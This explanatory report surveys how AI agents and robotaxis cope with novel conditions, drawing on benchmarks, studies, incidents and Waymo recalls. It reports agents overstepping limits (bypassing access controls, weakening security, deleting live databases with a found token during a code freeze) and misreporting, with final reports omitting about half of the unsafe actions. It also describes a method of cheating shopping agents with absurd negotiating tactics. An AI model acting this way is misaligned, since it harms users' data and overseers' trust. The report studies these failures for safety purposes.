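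The models tested were GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Command A Reasoning. The table shows the range of their results.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the answer was there | Runs in which it opened or used the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

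The agents' written reasoning gives little evidence that they ignored the file for a good reason, such as thinking that using it would be cheating or suspecting a trap. Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to judge the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B and of GLM-4.7 itself in runs where the agent had seen the answer and not used it. The judge found no case of suspicion, and an explicit preference for solving the task independently in at most 4.9% of cases. On the software repairs, more than 96% of these runs didn't mention the answer at all. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced it.

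The models could use the answer when something drew their attention to it. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used the file in 37% of runs under normal conditions. This rose to 53% when, on finding the file, it got a message asking whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and to 95% when the instructions told it to run the file.

Giving GPT-OSS-120B a dedicated file-editing tool raised its success rate on software repairs from 46.9% to 50.9%, but lowered its use of the planted answer from 17.4% to 11.3%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with a specialised tool starts using it right away instead of exploring first. If they are right, such tools may help agents with ordinary work but make them less likely to notice when that work has changed.

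They also suggest that the habit comes from training on expert runs, in which each command's output fits the expert's plan, so the model learns to check for expected output but not how to respond to anything else. They tried three kinds of training to correct this, including removing and restoring files in the middle of a task, but none made agents use the answer more often. Singh and colleagues had more success with altered environments, perhaps because an agent can't finish their tasks without dealing with the change, whereas it can ignore a helpful file and still succeed.

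### When persistence becomes unsafe

Persistence helps in AGNI's tasks. The models that adapted best took between 1.4 and 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on the originals, while the weakest three took less than one extra turn. But AGNI includes only tasks that were shown to be solvable. An agent at work has no such guarantee, and sometimes the right response to an obstacle is to stop and tell the user.

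In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do after ordinary errors. They gave agents simple, harmless requests, such as summarising a file or analysing data on a web page, and simulated one of seven errors, with no attacker involved. They ran nine models in five harnesses and used a language model to identify unsafe behaviour in records of the runs.

In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), the agent did or planned at least one thing rated as medium or high severity. These included searching private files unrelated to the request, bypassing access limits, weakening security settings and making false claims about the result. The agents' final reports left out about half of these behaviours. The next table gives the rates by type of error, excluding a small pilot with a Claude model.

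| Error | Runs with medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|
| A website refuses further requests for now | 91.7% |
| A protected file requires administrator rights | 89.4% |
| A file on the computer is missing | 80.6% |
| The agent lacks permission to read a file | 80.0% |
| A web page is missing | 69.5% |
| A web page loads without the requested details | 14.4% |
| A program needs a component that is missing | 10.6% |

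Language models are trained on many examples of missing pages and denied permissions, so the agents probably understood these error messages. They had more trouble accepting that they couldn't do what the user had asked.

The low rate for missing components fits this explanation. In that test, the user asked the agent to run a program and report whether one step had worked. The agent could fully answer the request by saying that the step had failed. In most of the other tests, an honest report of failure would have left the user without the summary or figure they wanted.

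A simple calculation shows how training could produce this tendency. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a task, and 0 for either failing or stopping to ask. If it has a probability $p$ of success by continuing, its expected reward is $p$, which is never lower than the reward for stopping. Now suppose that continuing also has a probability $q$ of causing harm with a cost of $C$. Continuing is then worthwhile only if

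$$p > qC$$

If an agent has a 10% chance of success and a 1% chance of causing harm 50 times as bad as success is good, it should stop, because the expected harm (0.01 × 50 = 0.5) is greater than the expected benefit (0.1). An agent that has only been rewarded for success, with no penalty for harm, has no reason to learn this. Lv and colleagues' agents, which had trained only on solvable tasks and made up answers to impossible ones, may have had the same problem.

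One run shows how an agent's workarounds can build up. A website temporarily refused to serve a data file. The agent looked for copies elsewhere, explored the rest of the site and found the owner's CV. It then used the contact details in the CV to email the owner and ask for the file. The email tool was simulated, so the owner never received the message.

In an earlier trial, an agent running GPT-5.2 couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it downloaded every text file it could find in the researcher's public code. One was an AI safety test set that included requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

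The 64.9% figure includes actions that the agent only planned or tried without success, as well as advice to the user to loosen a permission. People might reasonably disagree about some of the medium-severity cases, but the labels seem fairly reliable, because the grading model agreed with human experts on severity in 89.2% of the cases they checked. The errors clearly made a difference, since the same grading found only one medium-severity behaviour and no high-severity ones in 406 successful runs without an error.

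More reasoning didn't reduce unsafe behaviour, and it generally increased a few types, such as getting round access limits. Five of the 13 types of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common in newer and larger OpenAI models. In the pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, 53 of 80 runs contained unsafe behaviour, though the model was more honest in its reports, which left out 32% of the behaviours. When it was instructed to persist until it reached the goal, the number of unsafe behaviours rose from 39 to 52.

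Runs with unsafe behaviour tended to be longer, so Jha and colleagues considered limiting the number of steps. This is a crude remedy because it also stops agents that are making progress. A limit of three steps would have prevented 69.8% of the unsafe runs but cut off 49.8% of successful runs in which nothing was wrong. With a limit of ten, the figures were 20.0% and 10.6%.

Singh and colleagues count restoring write access to a read-only folder as a success, whereas Jha and colleagues count changing permissions to get past a denial as unsafe. The agent might type the same command in both cases, and whether it should depends on why the folder is read-only. Restoring access is helpful if a faulty update caused the problem, but it is a breach if a hospital locked the folder to protect patient records. AGNI's grader doesn't make this distinction, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an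 agent can complete a task by harmful means. An agent could therefore score highly for adaptation while doing some things a user wouldn't want.

### Two deleted databases

Coding agents have caused similar damage outside the laboratory. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live company database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent (Fortune, 2025). This wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems.

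The newsletter AI Eng Simplified reports that the agent admitted to "panicking in response to empty queries", meaning queries that returned no results. This is weak evidence, because a language model can give a plausible explanation of its actions that doesn't match how it chose them. Even if the explanation is right, empty results are routine in database work. Unfamiliar conditions were at most the trigger. The agent broke a rule that already covered the situation, and it had enough access for the mistake to do damage.

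The second incident involved PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. Gizmochina reports that the agent ran into a mismatch in account credentials and didn't ask for help. It searched the company's code and found an access token in another file. It used the token to delete a storage volume containing the live database at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

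The founder, Jer Crane (lifeof_jer), wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company has since added safeguards.

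Unfamiliar conditions had more to do with this case, but they still weren't the main cause. The agent had met an unexpected obstacle. According to Particle News, it later wrote that it had guessed how the volumes were shared between environments instead of checking. If so, it acted on a false assumption, much as agents do in AGNI's tasks. But no change had made the assumption false, and the agent could have checked it before doing something irreversible. This case is more like the runs that Jha and colleagues recorded, in which an ordinary error leads the agent to look for access that the user never offered.

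The systems around the agent also allowed a wrong guess to do serious damage. In a post copied on Readwise, Crane complains that a token created for routine work on web domains could also delete live data, that Railway asked for no confirmation, and that it kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the system treated the request like any other command because it came with a valid token. With a more limited token, the same guess would probably have produced another error message.

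### Strange arguments from other agents

An agent's surroundings can include other agents, which may say things it was not prepared for. Huang, Payne and colleagues tested this with a simple negotiation in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a 2026 study from Microsoft. A seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4, while a buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns to agree. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean leaves both better off, but a seller that accepts less than $4 does worse than if it had made no deal.

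When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without special instructions, neither side ever made a loss. A language model also invented about 30,000 odd negotiating tactics for the buyer by combining the task with ideas from 2,500 Wikipedia articles on mostly unrelated subjects. Many of them gave an absurd reason for a very low price. When the buyer used the invented tactics, the seller made a loss in 0.2% of negotiations when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% when it was GPT-5, and 17.1% when it was Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

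The effect on GPT-5 is small but probably real. With no losses in 1,000 rounds, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the same calculation that gives $3N$ trials for a failure rate of 1 in $N$. The 0.5% rate comes from thousands of rounds and is above that limit.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the tactics worked because they were unlike anything in the models' training. People write the training examples and the tests, so models learn to resist the tricks that work on people. Few examples show a model how to refuse a ridiculous argument, because such an argument wouldn't work on a person. The researchers also observed that the models resisted well-known tactics such as aggressive opening offers, which supports this explanation.

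They don't give a loss rate for those familiar tactics, however, and the buyer in the comparison rounds had no special tactics. Some of the losses might therefore come from the buyer insisting on a very low price, whatever reason it gave. A fairer test would have the buyer demand the same price with an ordinary argument.

The average also doesn't reflect how an opponent would use this weakness. It covers a huge number of tactics, most of which presumably fail against a strong model. But somebody who wanted to cheat a shopping agent could try thousands of them against their own copy of the model, keep the few that worked and use those every time.

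## How well do the newest models handle environments they have never seen?

Most of the tests so far change one part of a task the agent already knows. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple computer games, the agent has to work out everything for itself, including what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the games in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.50%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The strongest models can evidently now learn unfamiliar rules by experiment, at least when their software lets them remember what they have worked out. It is less clear how much this helps where experiments are dangerous.

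### How the games work

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The model might press a key, see a block turn, and guess that the block has to match a shape elsewhere on the grid. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

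The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and anything close to an existing game, so facts learned from the web should be little help. They also checked that the games differed from each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. These hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. People who build a harness can study the public games, and ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves. Public scores are therefore much weaker evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar games, and they aren't comparable with scores on the hidden games.

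### What a score means

The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compare the agent's number of actions on a level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores $(10/20)^2 = 0.25$, or 25%. One that takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 8 gets the maximum of 115%. An unfinished level scores nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

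A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

This score reflects both how many levels an agent finishes and how many actions it takes, so it is not a success rate. An agent could score about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline but finishing only 63% of the levels by weight.

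The baseline is also demanding because it is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. But only 145 of the 342 attempts it lists for the public games (42%) reached the end. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set, so a model that scores 100% is doing much better than a typical person.

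### Eight months of scores

The table shows results on the semi-private games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The provider adapter uses the developer's own settings to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
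| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. That score presumably comes from the adapter, since the standard score is so much lower. The same page lists 99.09% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

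Most cheaper models are still far behind. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81%, and Inkling 2 Small 2.55%. Inkling had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the model infers a pattern from a few worked examples. Inferring a rule from examples chosen by someone else seems to be a different skill from finding the rule by acting, though a poor harness might also explain part of the gap between its two scores.

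R&D World reports that in one run with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed, and on average 51.7% fewer per level.

### Why memory makes such a difference

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes. First, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

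The second cause was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame of 64 by 64 cells takes about 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most 42 frames. One late level in the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions. By the end of a level, a model could therefore have lost the frames from its start and everything it had learned on earlier levels.

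A list of an agent's moves doesn't preserve the reasoning behind them. Suppose an agent steps on a cross and its key turns blue. It suspects that the cross changes the key's colour and plans to step on the cross again to check. If the harness keeps only the move and the blue key, the agent loses both its hypothesis and its reason for stepping on the cross again.

Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and cut the text it wrote to a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's score in the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at both settings. More reasoning apparently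 made up for some of the lost memory, but made little difference when the memory was kept.

Astra's score depended on both a good model and good memory. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two settings in July but reached only 38.3%, on easier games. Constantin (2026) therefore goes too far in the headline of a report for The Next Web, which claims that Astra's score "came from a harness, not the model".

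François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests and co-founded the foundation, considers such settings fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. He also accepts that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores in the adapter column are therefore better evidence of what each model can do than of which model is best.

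### Writing the rules down as a program

Agents can do better still if they record what they learn in a form that a computer can check. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness in which the model writes its understanding of a game as a program. Given the current state and an action, the program predicts the next frame. The agent uses it in four ways:

1. It writes or revises the program to express its current guess about the rules.
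2. The harness replays every past move through the program and lists the wrong predictions. The program passes only if there are none.
3. The agent searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal or tests a doubtful rule. This uses no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time, and cancels the rest as soon as a prediction is wrong.

Schema's scores cover only the 25 public games. Together with OpenAI's figures, they show how GPT-5.6 Sol performed on those games in four harnesses.

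| Harness | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| With reasoning kept and old messages summarised | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, with lasting notes and code | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

Different teams ran the first two tests and the last two, so small details may have differed, but the model was the same. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its own coding harness and 99.2% in Schema.

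Zeng and colleagues then tested Schema with parts removed, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The full version scored 72.9%. The score fell to 62.3% without the check against past moves, and to 58.8% when prose notes replaced the program. It fell most, to 52.4%, when Schema no longer stopped at the first wrong prediction.

In one level, the agent had to collect fuel from stations that worked only once. Without the stopping rule, it treated them as reusable. It made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the agent's moves without the rule came after a prediction had failed. This resembles the behavior of the agents that kept calling broken tools. The harness largely prevents it by forcing the agent to examine the mismatch between its prediction and what happened.

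Checking a program against the whole history causes a problem if the rules change. The hospital robot has many records of successful trips in the main lift. After the policy changes, a program that sends the robot to the service lift fits the new evidence but contradicts the old records. To pass the check, the program would also have to represent when the rule changed.

Systems in the ARC Prize 2026 competition use some of the same ideas with far less computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs a compressed open model on a single graphics card, without internet access. The agent tests its guesses in short bursts of moves, then stores confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, but comparing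 the two scores doesn't show which system is better, because the leaderboard score isn't the final ranking. First place in the competition's separate prize for papers went to a method that keeps a full record of the game and lets the model search it with code.

These systems had preparation that a model in the standard harness doesn't get. For example, one of Frieder's selected submissions switched after six hours to a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the results to a combination of many design and training choices, so the files can't be the only cause.

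### Do the games resemble real work?

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argued that the games, like real tasks, require coping with novelty and ambiguity, planning, and adapting. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus was impressed by the system's ability to build a model of a new game, but called its robustness the key question. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

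The games leave out several things that make unfamiliar situations dangerous. Nothing on the grid moves until the agent acts, whereas Uber's test car had 5.6 seconds between detecting a pedestrian and hitting her. Replaying people's moves works, so the same moves must also have the same effects each time. An agent can therefore learn from one experiment what might take many tries with an unreliable lift.

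Mistakes in ARC-AGI-3 also do little harm to an agent's score. Some games have an undo key, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that an agent can restart a level at any time, which uses only one action. If the baseline for a level is 50 actions, an agent could ruin its position in nine moves, restart, finish in 40 more and still score 100%. Trying an unknown action to see what it does is therefore an excellent strategy in ARC-AGI-3, but it is dangerous on a live database. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database also acted on a guess, and it had no restart option.

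Another difference is that the agent knows from the start that it has to learn the rules. It has no successful routine that suddenly stops working, so the games barely test whether it would notice an unannounced change. GPT-6 Sol, from the same family as Astra, was far from perfect on AdaExploreBench, where a hidden rule changed partway through. The models and scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models that learn well can still be slow to notice that they need to learn again.

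Low scores on the games can mislead too. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, yet it completed most of the altered command-line tasks from Endless Terminals. This may be partly because the games are hard for models to see. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private set in March, cleared every level of all five. The rewritten games weren't exact copies and there were only five, but the early scores probably made models look worse at discovering rules than they were.

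The high scores are therefore good evidence that the best models can explore a small, stable world, work out its rules and plan with them. The official results from six months earlier showed little sign of this. The high scores are much weaker evidence that an agent will be careful when an experiment could hurt somebody, or will realise that a familiar building has new rules.

### One success or many

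An agent at work also has to succeed repeatedly. Researchers at Google tested this with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 easy questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

Requiring consistency lowered the scores because models often got a question right once and then wrong on another try or in a slightly different form. If a model had failed on the same few questions every time, its score would hardly have dropped. A hospital robot that reads signs correctly 97% of the time and relies on 50 signs a day would misread one or two daily. Real error rates on easy tasks may well be lower, because the researchers started from questions that some model had already got wrong.

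Most of the mistakes were visual, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests this weakness. The models receive each frame as text that gives the colour of every cell, so an agent could play the games perfectly and still misread a photograph of a lift notice.

### Does the benchmark stay novel?

Whether a game is new to a model depends on what the model has already learned. The ARC-AGI-3 technical report describes how a developer could prepare a model for the hidden games without ever seeing them. The model invents similar games, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the successful ones, perhaps millions of times. Each hidden game is still unfamiliar, but the model has practised games of the same kind.

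The foundation believes that something like this happened to its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 matched numbers to colours the way the tests do, although its instructions mentioned neither the tests nor this colour scheme. That strongly suggests the puzzles were well represented in its training data, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

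For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the hidden games unlike the public ones and tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official results, but it can't see what a company has trained its models on. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ended before the games came out scored at most 30% in the basic harness. Later models have done far better, perhaps because they learn better or because they were trained on similar games.

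Results on a different kind of game help distinguish between these explanations. DiG-bench, published in August, also hides its rules and goals but uses short strings of text instead of coloured grids. GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of September, so OpenAI had little time to train it on those games. In a basic harness and at maximum effort, the model won 19 of the 21 public games, and with Schema it won all 21. Practice on coloured grids alone is unlikely to explain these results, though both tests consist of small puzzles with well-defined goals.

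ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The first results on any such test are probably the most informative, because developers haven't had a chance to practise on it. For the same reason, a hospital would learn more from an unannounced trial in its own corridors than from a model's score on a published game after many attempts.

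## What unsafe decisions have driverless cars made in unusual situations?

The best-documented series of unsafe decisions by driverless cars comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued five recalls over how its cars behaved around school buses, floods, closed freeway lanes and people directing traffic. These situations are rare per mile but normal in a city, and most adult drivers know what to do in them.

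US law requires companies to report vehicle safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall of driverless cars is often a software update, so the cars may stay in service. Waymo's recall reports describe what the cars encountered, what they did and when the company found out. Because Waymo writes these reports itself, they are better evidence of what happened than of whether a fix worked.

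### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, other drivers generally have to stop and wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and met a bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, passing near the children, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

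Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars, while waiting for a school bus, sometimes calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to clear the path. The cars' software included a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature caused the problem only after a new software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

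The cars had therefore begun to respond correctly before a second rule overrode the first. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and the combination wouldn't confuse a careful driver, because a bus with its stop arm out isn't about to drive off.

Waymo finished installing a fix for cars that illegally passed school buses on 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles the following month. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Austin's school district disagreed. Its letter, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, described a car that passed a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the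 car, and "while the student was still in the road".

The fix doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said that every car had the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026. The cars may well have improved, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

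At least one of the later incidents had a different cause, so removing the August fault could not have prevented it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is still preliminary.

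Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Human drivers make this mistake too, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before deciding on the recall. A fair comparison would require the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, which totals such as the 19 violations in Austin don't provide.

### Flooded roads

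On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car identified the water as potentially impassable but kept driving at a reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

A careful driver who can't tell how deep the water is will stop and find another route. The detour takes a few minutes, whereas driving into deep water can mean losing control of the car. The car had already detected the flood, so better flood detection wouldn't have helped. Its failure is more like that of the software agents that wrote down a workplace rule and then broke it.

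The recall covers only higher-speed roads, where a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind. The software may have balanced that risk wrongly against the risk of not stopping, though the recall report doesn't say so.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. In effect, the company narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which they are meant to work.

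Such a restriction reduces how often a car encounters a flood, but it doesn't make the car better at handling one. It also depends on someone predicting where water will collect. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix in May, and *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) described that work as unfinished on 10 November.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. Five months later, its cars started driving into roadworks. The table's dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The dates of the autumn incidents and recalls come from two journalists' accounts of the later filings, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

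| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past a ramp closure sign into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs the fix, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
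| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | California announces the restriction, and news of Waymo's national freeway pause follows |
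| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

The 13 entries in April and May had more than one cause. In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise the signs that closed the ramps. In the Bay Area, they failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second possibility resembles the school-bus fault, because avoiding hazards is normally right but should not take a car through a line of cones.

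In May, a self-driving Waymo car carrying a passenger on US 101 drove into a construction zone. It "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", the passenger said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), and police followed it. A careful driver would have moved over well before the cones. One who entered the closed lane by mistake would have slowed to a crawl, watched for workers and left at the first safe opening.

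The June fix made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help.

Even so, the autumn figures look much like those from the spring. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fix clearly did not solve the problem, though the cars may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, which would mean the rate per mile fell.

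The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, cited two incidents when it announced its restriction. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass a police roadblock on Interstate 280. Press reports give different dates for the roadblock incident, 10 November in Maxwell's (2026) *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* and 6 November in Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Rivers puts the construction incident a day before the roadblock incident.

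The three cars therefore entered the Burlingame closure on either 5 or 9 November. The later date seems more likely, because the recall filing also lists three cars on 9 November. Either way, the filing shows that cars entered closed lanes three days after the latest software update.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV's restriction applies to both of Waymo's permits, for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To resume driverless trips there, it must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

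Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). At the end of November, the closed-lane recall still had no permanent remedy, and Waymo's only protection was to keep the cars off freeways.

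### Police officers who override the usual rules

The police roadblock on Interstate 280 was what Californians call a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or stop all the traffic behind them so that somebody can clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. Officers were holding a line of cars while a crew removed debris. The Waymo car approached the line and tried to get round it, edging towards a gap near the patrol cars and briefly using the shoulder. Officers closed the gap, and the car went back into the line.

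In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him because he had never heard of one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A driver can respond correctly without knowing the manoeuvre's name or purpose, as long as they know that police cars with flashing lights across the road mean nobody should pass.

The June fix had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen anywhere on a freeway, so the fix may not have applied here. Nobody has published a technical explanation of the car's behaviour.

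Waymo's second November recall concerned how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand, for example when the signals at a junction have failed. The cars did not reliably stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. A careful driver obeys the officer even if the light is green, because the officer's signal temporarily overrides the light. Waymo had already installed a software fix when it filed the recall on 19 November, but there has been little time to find out whether it works.

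Hogan argues that these situations are hard because driving is partly social. For example, a driver may have to decide whether the person waving cars through a red light is really a police officer. That seems right for many encounters between road users, but it is a weaker excuse in the roadblock case, because several patrol cars with their lights on are about as clear as a signal to drivers can be.

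### Why every car makes the same mistake

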